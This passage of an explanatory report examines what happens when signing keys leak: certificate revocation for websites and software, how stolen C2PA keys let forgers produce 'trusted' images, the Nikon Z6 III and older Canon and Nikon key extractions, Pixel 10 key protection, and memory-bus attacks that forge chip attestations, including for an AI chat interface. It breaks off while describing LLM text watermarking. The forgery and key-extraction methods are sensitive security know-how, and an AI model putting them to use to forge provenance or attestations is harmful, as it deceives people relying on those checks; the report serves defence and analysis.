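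Some of the owners who did reply had misunderstood the danger. In a reply shown in slides that Boneff, Ferry and colleagues presented at the Real World Crypto conference, one owner called the leak a historical exposure because the website now used a different key. But browsers accept the old certificate until it expires or an authority revokes it, so a thief with the leaked key can put that certificate on a fake copy of the site. Among the certificates that the researchers could not check on a live site, nearly 22% belonged to sites that had switched to a different key.

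Certificate authorities acted much faster than owners. According to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed* (2026), the researchers sent nine authorities 2,193 certificates, with a signature made by each leaked key as proof, and the authorities revoked most of the certificates within 48 hours. So most of the delay between discovery and revocation came before the authorities received proof. In January 2026, Firefox's revocation data still showed 84 certificates as valid, and the researchers found another 78 valid ones among those the data did not cover.

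### How checking tools learn of a revocation

Certificate authorities have traditionally announced revocations by publishing certificate revocation lists, which a checking tool downloads, and by running servers that report the status of a single certificate under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Both methods depend on the tool reaching the authority at the moment of the check. If it can't, it must either reject a certificate that is probably good or accept one whose key may have been stolen.

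Windows generally accepts a signature when it cannot check whether the certificate has been revoked. Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that were never reachable during their 2017 study, and 788 certificates that gave no address for checking revocation. Some programs signed with such certificates looked normal to the user. In another 19 cases, the certificate authority's list showed the certificate as revoked while its server reported it as valid. Windows checked the server first, did not check the list, and let the malware run.

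Sometimes an authority can no longer announce a revocation. Windows normally requires the authority's revocation list to be signed with the key of the same intermediate certificate that issued the stolen one. When the intermediate certificate expires, one common standard requires the authority to destroy that key. The authority then cannot sign a new list that Windows will accept, although signatures on old timestamped malware stay valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this position "ghost certificates", and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 misused and unrevoked certificates in their data, or 39%, met the conditions.

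Web browsers have been moving away from live revocation checks. An OCSP request adds 100 to 300 milliseconds to a connection and travels unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can see which site someone is visiting. Tools may also store a "valid" reply for up to seven days, and an attacker can replay it during that time. Ferry and colleagues recount that the industry made OCSP optional for website certificates in March 2024, and that Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate authorities, shut down its OCSP servers in August 2025.

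Browser makers now collect revocations and send them to users in advance. Google sends Chrome a short list of high-risk certificates and can update it several times a day. Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses the revocations of nearly all website certificates into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day and updates every 12 hours. The browser can then check a certificate without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking the connection. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can build such a compact list because the Certificate Transparency logs record which certificates exist. Software signing has no comparable public record.

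The maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If owners also change the key at each renewal, a stolen key becomes useless within weeks even if nobody notices the theft. Expiry helps less with signed files, because it does not affect those the thief has already signed and timestamped.

### Choosing the date to revoke from

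When a certificate authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it also chooses the date from which the revocation applies. Only files with an earlier trusted timestamp stay valid, so choosing an earlier date invalidates more malware but also more legitimate software.

Suppose a company gets a certificate on 1 January and signs a program on 1 February. On 10 March a thief copies the key, and on 15 March he signs a piece of malware that nobody finds. The company, unaware of the theft, signs a second program on 1 April. The thief signs another piece of malware on 20 April. An antivirus company discovers the April malware in September, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate on 10 September. All four files have trusted timestamps.

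| Revoked from | Program, 1 February | Malware, 15 March | Program, 1 April | Malware, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January (issue) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 10 March (theft) | Valid | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 20 April (first known malware) | Valid | Valid | Valid | Rejected |
| 10 September (announcement) | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Backdating the revocation to the day of the theft gives the best result, but in September nobody knows that date. The authority knows about 20 April, and if it uses that date, the signature on the undiscovered malware from March remains valid. Even the right date would invalidate the signature on the program the company signed on 1 April, because its timestamp falls after the theft.

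The timestamps matter just as much. If the checking tool relied on a date the signer wrote into the file, the thief could backdate his malware to 1 February and the tool would still accept it.

VeriSign revoked the Realtek certificate used to sign Stuxnet from the date on which the thieves had signed the malware. Kim and colleagues found that this also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed after that date. Other certificate authorities have chosen dates that were too late. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates (nearly 24%) had a revocation date later than the first known malware, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures. In the 2018 study, the largest such error was 1,019 days. These counts cover only discovered malware, so the true error rate is probably higher.

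An authority that doubts the date can revoke a certificate from the day it was issued, as authorities did for 69.5% of the certificates in Zhao and colleagues' count. This rejects all the malware signed with the certificate but also all the honest files, though a software company can re-sign its programs with a new key and release them as an update.

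## What can a thief do with a Content Credentials signing key?

A stolen Content Credentials key works much like a stolen software-signing key, because C2PA relies on the same kinds of certificate and timestamp. Following an honest photograph through the checks, and then a forged one, shows what a thief can do with the key.

### From a photograph to the verdict "trusted"

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture. One may give the camera model and another the time. A third gives the kind of source, using a fixed vocabulary that distinguishes a camera picture from a screenshot or the output of a trained model.

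One assertion contains a hash of the image, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the record to that exact file. The camera then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form a manifest, which the camera usually stores inside the image file.

This way a single signature protects the whole record. If someone paints the water out of the image, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they correct that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they also correct the claim, the signature is no longer valid, and they need the signing key to make a new one.

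The camera can also send a hash of its signature to a timestamp authority and store the signed reply. But this step is optional, and the camera may have no internet connection.

C2PA defines three grades of result for a picture opened in a checking tool, each stricter than the last. A file is well-formed if the tool can read the record without errors. It is valid if the hashes and the signature also match and the certificate is in date and not revoked. It is trusted if the tool can also trace the certificate to an authority on the trust list. That authority may have certified the camera through an intermediate authority, so the tool follows the chain of certificates until it reaches a listed one, called a trust anchor. Timestamp authorities have their own trust list, described in *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that publishes the main open-source software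 for making and checking Content Credentials.

None of these checks tests whether the flood happened. C2PA gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs the image it captures, but viewers may mistake that image for a picture of a real event.

### The same checks on a forgery

Suppose a thief has copied the camera's signing key. He generates a picture of a flood that never happened and writes the assertions the camera would have written. He doesn't have to steal the certificate, because every picture the camera has signed comes with a copy of it.

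| Check | What the tool confirms | Why the forgery passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The record is complete and readable | The thief can use ordinary C2PA software |
| Assertions | Each one matches its hash in the claim | The thief wrote both |
| Hard binding | The image matches the hash in the record | The thief computed the hash from the forged image |
| Signature | It matches the public key in the certificate | The thief signed with the real key |
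| Certificate chain | It leads to an authority on the trust list | The certificate is the camera's own |
| Timestamp, if there is one | A listed authority stamped the signature | An honest authority will stamp any hash it receives |
| Revocation, if the tool looks | The authority has not withdrawn the certificate | Nobody has reported the theft yet |

The thief can also start from a real photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which someone strips the manifest from a file and attaches another with different assertions. With a stolen key, the thief could remove the manifest from a rival's photograph and sign the photograph as if it came from the camera whose key he stole.

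Only the timestamp forces the thief to make a choice, because he cannot backdate it. If he includes one and claims the flood happened two years ago, it will show that the signature is new, which should make a careful checker doubt that the photo is a camera original. If he omits it, nothing contradicts his date, but the forgery will stop passing validation when the certificate expires.

A forged picture can also gain a valid signature from an uncompromised key. Suppose a picture editor at a newspaper crops the fake flood picture in a program that supports C2PA. The program keeps the camera's manifest as the record of an "ingredient", adds its own manifest and signs it with its own uncompromised key. C2PA bases trust in a file on the most recent signature and describes validating ingredients as optional. A tool that skips this validation would go on accepting the cropped picture even after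 the authority had revoked the camera's certificate.

### C2PA's own entry on stolen keys

According to the security considerations that C2PA publishes alongside its specification, a thief can put a manifest that passes validation on any file. However, the thief can sign only as the key's owner, and only until an authority revokes the certificate and the revocation reaches the people he wants to deceive.

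Since version 2.0 of the specification, the signer has been a product, such as a camera or an app, rather than a person or an organisation. A thief with one camera's key cannot sign as a different camera, but he can write any photographer's name into the assertions. In a neighbouring entry, on misusing a key without copying it, C2PA warns that viewers may assume the camera maker has checked such a name. It advises signing services to refuse any assertion that their product never makes. This doesn't stop a thief who has copied the key, because he can sign without going through the service.

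How long a thief can use the key depends on revocation. C2PA's guidance "highly" recommends, but does not require, that certificates include the information a tool needs to look up their status. If a certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA's fallback is to remove the trust anchor from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on it. If an authority has certified the products of twenty companies and one of them loses a key, removing the anchor would stop the thief but also discredit the other nineteen companies' pictures, including those signed years before the theft.

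In the same document, C2PA assumes that attackers do not have the private keys of signers or timestamp authorities, though they may try to get them. This is compatible with the entry on stolen keys if the assumption covers only what attackers have at the start, since they could steal a key later. But it means that C2PA's central promise, that a checking tool will detect tampering with a record, holds only while the keys stay secret. C2PA does not estimate how likely a theft is.

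### What the 2026 security analysis found

Golaszewski and colleagues tested that promise in the first independent security analysis of the whole system. Most work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs a photo forensics service, has criticised C2PA in detail since it launched in 2021.

Their study includes a formal analysis of version 2.2 of the specification, using a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The researchers describe the messages that the camera, the timestamp authority and the checking tool exchange, and give the program a situation, such as the tool having just accepted a photograph. The program works out every essentially different sequence of events that could have led there, assuming that an attacker can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. If the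 camera and the tool have the same information in every case, the design is sound on that point.

The camera and the tool always agreed on the assertions but not always on the timestamp, according to the summary of a talk that Golaszewski and colleagues gave in February 2026. The camera has to sign before the authority can stamp the signature, so the camera's signature cannot cover the stamp. Anyone can therefore remove the stamp and get a new one for the same signature. The researchers did this with a signed image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker displayed the changed date without warning that it might not be the original.

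After a key theft, this fault can make genuine pictures look forged. It does not let a thief backdate a forgery, because a replacement stamp from an honest timestamp authority can only carry a later date. Suppose a photographer signs and timestamps a picture in March, a thief copies her key in June, and the certificate authority revokes her certificate from June onwards. Her picture should still be accepted as genuine, because its stamp is older than the theft. But somebody who wants to discredit it can replace the March stamp with one from July and circulate that copy, which will look like one of the thief's forgeries. She can still prove that the picture predates the theft if she has kept the original file.

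The most serious finding for stolen keys is that the C2PA specification lets each tool decide whether to check for revocation, even though its definition of a valid file requires a certificate that has not been revoked. Tools that do check may use only OCSP, the protocol for asking an authority about a single certificate. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since each query reveals to the authority roughly whose picture someone is viewing. With a phone like the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for each photograph, the query would identify the exact picture.

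Golaszewski and colleagues point out that a published list of revoked certificates would be better for privacy, because the authority wouldn't learn which certificate someone was checking. C2PA forbids such lists. A list could become very long if every phone picture has its own certificate, but it would be better to compress it, as Firefox does for website certificates, than to go without one.

In February the researchers wrote that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. In April they wrote that it achieves none of its security goals, and gave the use of compromised keys as a reason why all of them fail. These statements can both be right. The formal result on assertions holds as long as every key is secret. But if a thief has a key and tools don't check whether it has been revoked, he can produce any assertions he wants without the tools detecting anything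 wrong. C2PA's assumption that attackers have no keys explains much of the difference between its description of the system and its critics' description.

A forger can falsify some records without a key. The specification lets a camera exclude part of the file from the hard binding so that someone can later delete a location, for instance, without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in this unprotected part. The researchers replaced the position in a signed photograph with a false one, and a checker called Proofmode Verify displayed the false position without a warning.

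They also found that approved checkers contradict each other, sometimes even on whether AI made an image. They give three reasons: signed records do not state which version of the specification they follow, tools may ignore malformed fields, and nobody examines a tool's source code before approving it.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) dates to 5 January, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. By the researchers' account, two faults persisted from version 2.2 through 2.4, since revocation checks were still optional and timestamps could still be replaced.

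C2PA does not appear to have answered the study directly. In a white paper published before the study, C2PA (2025) defended its design as built on "established & battle-tested technologies", which also secure websites and signed PDF files. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is battle-tested but object to how C2PA has put the parts together. The comparison with websites rather supports their objection, because browser makers now send users lists of revoked certificates in advance.

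C2PA and the researchers may disagree little about timestamps. C2PA's security document already describes how someone could replace a timestamp. In its example, a person in a video makes an important statement shortly before a related event, and a later timestamp makes it look as if they spoke only afterwards. C2PA suggests adding another signature that covers the original timestamp, which is close to what the researchers propose. They disagree over whether to leave this to each signer or build it into the standard.

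### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon had to revoke signing certificates in 2025, although nobody had stolen a key. On 27 August it released firmware for its Z6 III camera and a service that gave each registered camera a certificate for signing photographs. The service, officially still in beta, was mainly for media organisations and for photographers whose work has to be trusted.

A week later, on 3 September, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) carried a report from Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a screen showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!". He then used the signing camera's multiple-exposure mode to blend that picture with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result as its own, although everything visible in it came from the first picture,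 and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack stressed that he had not broken the camera's cryptography.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to its notices in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. A sceptic could have dismissed Horshack's first picture as a photograph of a screen, which any camera will sign. Over the next two weeks, he therefore wrote software to put any digital image into a file that the camera would accept as one of its own, and used it to get the signing camera to certify the pug pilot, an image he had generated with Google's Gemini. The colours came out almost monochrome because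 he had not finished the conversion.

In the third week of September, Nikon wrote to registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service and that their signed images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Revoking only Horshack's certificate would have achieved little, because any of these cameras could have signed a false picture in the same way. Revoking them all did fairly little harm, since the service had run for only nine days before its suspension. After several years of use, the same step would have discredited the archives of entire news agencies.

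The revocation almost certainly took effect in September 2025, at least for Horshack's camera, although Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November. PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's images already failed when someone forced a checking tool to look up the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues also write, in a summary dated 23 April 2026, that Adobe's checker still accepted the image "over six months later". That fits a revocation in September, since one in November would have been less than six months old.

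Nikon therefore took less than three weeks from the first public report to the revocation, about half the 38 days that Kim and colleagues found typical for misused software certificates. Horshack himself said Nikon had done everything it could. Even so, the exposure continued in two places that Nikon did not control.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that a Nikon Z6 III deleted its certificate when the owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, but a camera that stayed offline could go on signing. An owner who wanted to produce false pictures only had to keep the camera disconnected. Nikon would have had even less control over a copied key, because there would have been no camera from which to delete the certificate.

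The checking tools were also a problem. The standard software could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but it did so only if somebody changed the settings. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used checker, to make this check the default. More than six months after the revocation, the pug image still passed Adobe's checker, and a user who compared that result with Verifieddit's would not have learned which to believe or why.

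### Whether the C2PA software could leak keys

A thief may also get a key through flaws in the software that uses it. On 14 July, Adobe's *Security updates available for Content Credentials SDK* (2026), bulletin APSB26-80, announced fixes for twelve flaws in the open-source C2PA software. One of them, CVE-2026-48295, is classed as "Insufficiently Protected Credentials" and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or any action by a user.

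"Credentials" in this category can mean passwords, access tokens or keys, and Adobe does not specify which it means. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48295* (2026), mentions only the disclosure of sensitive information. A page by the security company SentinelOne, also titled *CVE-2026-48295*, lists signing keys among the exposed material, but according to a disclaimer on the page, the text is AI-generated, and Adobe's bulletin does not confirm the claim.

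The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* describes two ways to sign. A company can enter its private key in the software's settings, or it can enter the address of a separate signing service that holds the key. If the flaw exposed the settings, it could have exposed the keys of companies that used the first method. It is reasonable for those companies to replace their keys as a precaution, but no published evidence shows that the flaw exposed any.

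The bulletin also lists CVE-2026-48353, a clearer route to stealing keys, which companies often store in files. This flaw let an attacker read arbitrary files on a computer after getting a user to take some action. Adobe fixed another file-reading flaw on 25 August. It knew of no attacks using any of these flaws.

Flaws in the software that checks credentials could let a forger succeed without stealing anything. On 11 August 2026 Adobe fixed one, CVE-2026-48437, in how its software validates certificates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it as a way to bypass a security feature if the victim opens a malicious link. Adobe's *Content Credentials SDK* (2026) lists six security bulletins for this software between May and September 2026. That number partly reflects how many outside researchers had started to examine the software,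 but it also means that a checker whose owner has not updated it since the spring has many known flaws.

### Revocation and the trust list in late 2026

More than a year after the Nikon case, the standard software still does not ask the certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked unless the user turns that option on, according to the Initiative's settings reference. Checks against the trust list are on by default, with a note that the C2PA specification requires them.

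A user who turns on live lookups may still get an out-of-date answer. To avoid the need for these lookups, C2PA lets the signer ask the authority about the certificate when signing and store the reply in the file. The software checks for a stored reply first and asks the authority only if it finds none. A forgery made on the day of the theft can therefore carry a genuine reply from that day stating that the certificate was good. To get a current answer, the user has to turn on a second option, which makes the software ask the authority first.

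Google has published checking software, written to version 2.4, that makes no live lookups. It examines a reply stored in the file, or records that it skipped the check if there is none. The file passes if the certificate's status is "good or unknown". This would catch a file containing a reply that lists its certificate as revoked, but a forger is unlikely to include such a reply.

For the first years of Content Credentials, tools relied on an interim trust list. In June 2025 C2PA launched a conformance programme, which approves products, and an official list of the authorities that may issue their signing certificates. SSL.com, one of the early additions, joined the list on 22 September 2025 (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025). An authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy and may issue signing certificates only to approved products. Each certificate includes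 an assurance level, which grades how well the product protects its key.

C2PA's approval of a product is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. C2PA writes that products undergo a conformance and security evaluation. But according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a talk Scott Perry gave in May 2025, applicants in the first phase would declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme and found that it approved products without technical review. That version also set no security requirements for tools that check credentials, so a tool could be approved even if it didn't check for revocations.

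C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026, with no further additions or updates. Certificates under it remain usable until they expire, and C2PA wrote that anything signed during a certificate's lifetime will "always be considered valid" under the old rules. Read literally, that includes forgeries made with a stolen key. A compromised authority also can't be removed from a list that is no longer updated. The Initiative's checking site was to label these older credentials separately, so users could at least see that they fall under the old rules.

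With ordinary settings, checking tools in late 2026 enforce only the broader of C2PA's two remedies, which is to remove a certificate authority from the trust list. If the authority instead revokes a single stolen certificate, many tools will probably miss the revocation. If C2PA removes the authority, tools will reject the forgeries as soon as they load the new list, but they will also reject every genuine picture that depends on that authority.

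## Can cameras, phones and chips keep their signing keys safe?

Many checking tools never detect that a key has been revoked, so it matters a great deal how hard the key is to steal. A company that signs files in its own data centre controls who can enter the building and log in to the machines, but a camera maker hands the customer the signing key inside the camera, and the customer may be the forger. He can take the camera apart or load his own software onto it, with nobody watching and no deadline, and if he ruins it he can buy another. The maker can't keep the key on its own premises because the camera has to sign a picture when someone presses the shutter, often far from any network.

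### Canon and Nikon, 2010 and 2011

Camera makers were selling image verification to police forces, insurers and news agencies long before C2PA existed. Canon's version, Original Decision Data, added a short code to each picture. Customers could use the code to check whether anyone had altered the picture if they bought a smart card and Windows software, which cost about $700 as a kit. The Associated Press used the system, according to Computerworld.

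In November 2010 the Russian password-recovery company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to add authentication data to altered pictures. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that the fakes, including one of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon, passed verification by Canon's own kit.

Canon's code depended on a shared secret, so the checking kit had to hold or compute the same key as the camera. ElcomSoft analyst Sklyarov (2011) explained in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* that in the second version of the system, every camera of a given model had the same 256-bit key. Anyone who extracted the key from one EOS 30D could forge pictures from any other EOS 30D.

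The third version, released in 2007, gave each Canon camera its own key. Sklyarov found that a forger with any one camera's key could still produce valid codes that appeared to come from any other camera, although separate keys should have confined the damage to one. Apparently the kit took the serial number from the picture file and could not detect that the key belonged to a different camera.

An official evaluation had not prevented any of this. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* records that a Canon system built around the EOS-1D Mark III was certified in August 2007 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The certificate was for EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels.

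Sklyarov judged that Canon could do "nothing" for the cameras it had already sold. In new models, it could move the calculation to a separate chip that never releases the key, and stop the camera from running other people's code. Sklyarov reported the flaw to Canon in September 2010 and was still waiting for a response the following spring, although an ElcomSoft spokeswoman had told Computerworld that a senior Canon manager acknowledged receiving the report.

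Nikon used an RSA key pair, so nobody could learn to forge signatures by taking apart its checking software. But the signing key was stored in the camera. In *Nikon Image Authentication System*, Katalov (2011) announced that ElcomSoft, which he runs, had extracted the key and made forgeries that passed Nikon's check.

He wrote that the theft invalidated the signatures of all nine models he listed as affected, which implies that they shared one key. A reader of Photography Bay (2011) noticed that all four sample forgeries named the same model, the D3X, so the evidence he published doesn't quite settle whether they shared a key.

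Nikon had one advantage over a camera maker today, because it supplied the checking software itself and could have rejected the old key in a single update. But the update would also have rejected every genuine picture signed with that key, and a new key stored in the same way would have been just as easy to extract. Katalov predicted that Nikon would do nothing. In July 2011 Nikon's American branch confirmed that websites were reporting false authentications and gave customers a telephone number. Its notice, reprinted in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011), mentions no fix.

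Cryptographers already knew about this danger. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-authoring a paper fifteen years earlier on how a camera system could cope with the loss of its secret key.

### How the Pixel 10 protects its keys

Newer designs follow much of Sklyarov's advice. Canon and the news agency Reuters tested one prototype with Starling Lab, a Stanford-based research group. Each camera has its own private key, programmed at the factory and held in secure hardware. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* asserts that nobody can extract or clone such keys. Google makes a weaker claim about the Titan M2, the security chip in its Pixel 10 phones, describing it as strongly resistant to extraction.

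The Pixel 10 is the best-documented example of these defences. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe what has to happen before the phone can sign a photograph:

1. The Titan M2 generates a key pair for the camera app and keeps the private half inside the chip.
2. The phone produces an attestation, a signed statement about its own hardware and software. It shows that the chip really did create the key, that the phone started up with an approved version of Android, how recently that software received security updates, and which app asked for the key.
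3. Google's certificate authority checks the attestation and issues a certificate for the public half of the pair.
4. The camera app signs one photograph with the key and never uses that key again.

The Titan M2 has passed AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of vulnerability testing in the Common Criteria. A thief who did extract a key from it could sign a forgery. But Google's app never uses the same certificate for two different images, so if the original photograph were also in circulation, the shared certificate would be a sign of forgery.

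A thief who could forge the attestation could make keys on an ordinary computer and have Google certify as many as he wanted. Single-use keys would not limit that damage.

Google's privacy rules could also make the clean-up harder. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* points out that the issuer can still recognise each single-use certificate it issued. But Google says it keeps no logs connecting certificates to users and cannot link a user's images to one another. If so, Google would probably struggle to find and revoke a compromised phone's other certificates.

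The Pixel 10 also compromises on timestamps. It issues its own so that it can stamp photographs offline, using a clock that the user's part of Android cannot change. The clock synchronises whenever the phone is online and otherwise keeps running as long as the phone has power. Because the stamp comes from the same device as the signature, it is weaker evidence after a key theft than one from an independent organisation. An attacker who broke both the signing chip and the protected clock could backdate a forgery.

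### When the wrong program uses the key

Keeping a key inside the device does not stop someone from misusing it there, as Horshack's Nikon images showed. Young and colleagues observe that most platforms have hardware that prevents anyone from copying a key, but very little to stop an unauthorised program from using it.

The difficulty is greatest on ordinary computers. The owner of a PC is usually its administrator, and most operating systems let an administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes Content Credentials. Suppose an editing app signs each finished picture with a key kept in a secure chip. The owner could alter the app to describe a generated image as a photograph. The chip would still sign it, because it receives only a hash and can't check the description behind it.

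A remedy would have to protect more than the key. Young and colleagues want the program that writes and signs the record to run in a secure enclave, a part of the computer that even the administrator cannot interfere with. The information that enters the enclave needs protection too, or the owner could feed a generated image into an untampered program. They suggest secure connections from the camera sensor or microphone, a fixed list of apps that may request a signature, and a ban on statements typed in by the user. On a PC, this would mean rebuilding most applications.

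They consider the problem "relatively tractable" on phones. Android and iOS keep apps apart from one another and from the phone's owner. Both can also detect when someone has removed the manufacturer's restrictions, and attest that the expected program is running unmodified. These protections don't help if the approved program itself has a flaw, and Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that their system depends on the app and operating system being sound and up to date.

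Because of these weaknesses, Young and colleagues expect signing on local devices to produce misleading records, including real pictures marked as synthetic. They worry that these errors will damage the reputation of records signed in the cloud, where a company's administrators control the signing service. They still want to keep local signing. A photographer in a conflict zone may have no internet connection, or good reason not to use one, and her pictures may be among those that most need proof of origin.

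### Assurance levels

Since version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a manufacturer can get signing certificates that reflect how secure its device or app is when it creates and signs a record. A checking tool can then treat a signature from a well-protected phone differently from one made by a program on a laptop.

The grades slightly predate version 2.3. Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that Google's camera app already had Assurance Level 2, the highest then defined. To reach that level, a product must supply hard-to-forge evidence rooted in its hardware, such as the attestation that a Pixel sends with its requests. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some levels were still to come, and Google says it is helping C2PA define stricter ones.

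Lynch and Hanna also write that Android apps are currently the only mobile apps that can reach Level 2. Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, describe Apple's and Google's phones as similarly capable of protecting a signing program. Both accounts can be right if Apple's phones are secure enough but do not yet provide evidence of this in the form C2PA requires. Google has a commercial interest in the distinction between Android and Apple phones.

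Level 2 seems more trustworthy than the conformance programme's early self-declared approvals, because Google's certificate authority checks a Pixel's evidence before certifying a key. But the level will protect viewers only if they can see it. When Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had no guidance on how security levels should affect what a checking tool displays, and they expected practice to vary between platforms. If a site puts the same badge on every valid signature, a forger has no reason to avoid poorly protected devices.

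### Machines that attest which model is running

In data centres, attestation can also link an AI output to a particular model. Suppose a newspaper wants readers to be able to check that a transcript it published came from an unmodified copy of a certain transcription model. The newspaper runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with an attestation key. The signed statement can also include a hash of the transcript. A reader checks that the key's certificate leads back to the chip maker and that the software's hash matches the published model.

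This argument holds only if the attestation key stays in the chip. In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys from Intel machines in two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both used an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers worked out the key from the repetitions.

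WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, broke SGX, Intel's system for protecting individual programs, on servers with older DDR4 memory. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker with the extracted key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, write that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then use it to sign attestations for software that had no protection.

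Nvidia's graphics chips, which run most large AI models, have their own attestation system. Chuang and colleagues used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were theirs, and ran a chat interface for a language model. The interface passed Nvidia's check even though it had none of the protections it was supposed to have. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

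The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, a related attack by researchers in Leuven and Birmingham, that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, so it would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason.

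No software update can repair the chips already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel switched to weaker encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte, which large AI models need. An optional mode on newer Intel processors helps against Battering RAM, but Intel does not claim that it stops the other two attacks.

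The fixes under way are meant to establish where a machine is. An ordinary attestation shows which chip and software are running but not who has the machine. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual writes that he could run the firmware Google publishes for its protected virtual machines in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do identify the operator, though Amazon's Nitro system lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide.

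Intel has published a standard way for a data centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a given processor. The tools for using it were not yet available when the essay appeared. Meanwhile, some services accept attestations only from specific processors they know are in secure buildings. A forger would then need the key of one of those processors, which would mean getting equipment past the guards or recruiting someone inside. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once the equipment is in place, so even a short visit might be enough.

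Location checks give less protection against attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan server processor derives its attestation keys. An attacker who broke into a well-guarded data centre over the network might therefore be able to steal an attestation key without anyone entering the building.

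In the newspaper's case, a forged attestation would let someone write the transcript by hand and attribute it to the model. Even a genuine attestation supports only model attribution. For service attribution, readers also need proof of who operates the machine, and the operator is often the party with the most to gain from a false statement. An attestation from a machine in the newspaper's own office therefore adds little to the newspaper's word. If a large cloud company runs the machine and signs a statement of where it is, the attestation is reasonable evidence even if the newspaper is dishonest, because the newspaper can't easily reach the hardware.

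## What happens when a watermark key leaks?

A camera needs its signing key only when somebody takes a picture, so the key can stay in a chip that does little else. A model uses its text watermark key for every word it writes, so every server that runs the model needs access to the key. The key is also a shared secret, like a SecurID seed, so the detector needs it too.

### The red-green watermark

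Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a text watermark that later schemes, including Google's, use for comparison. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes the scores just before that:

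1. The software hashes the preceding word, or the last few, together with the secret key, and feeds the result to a random number generator.
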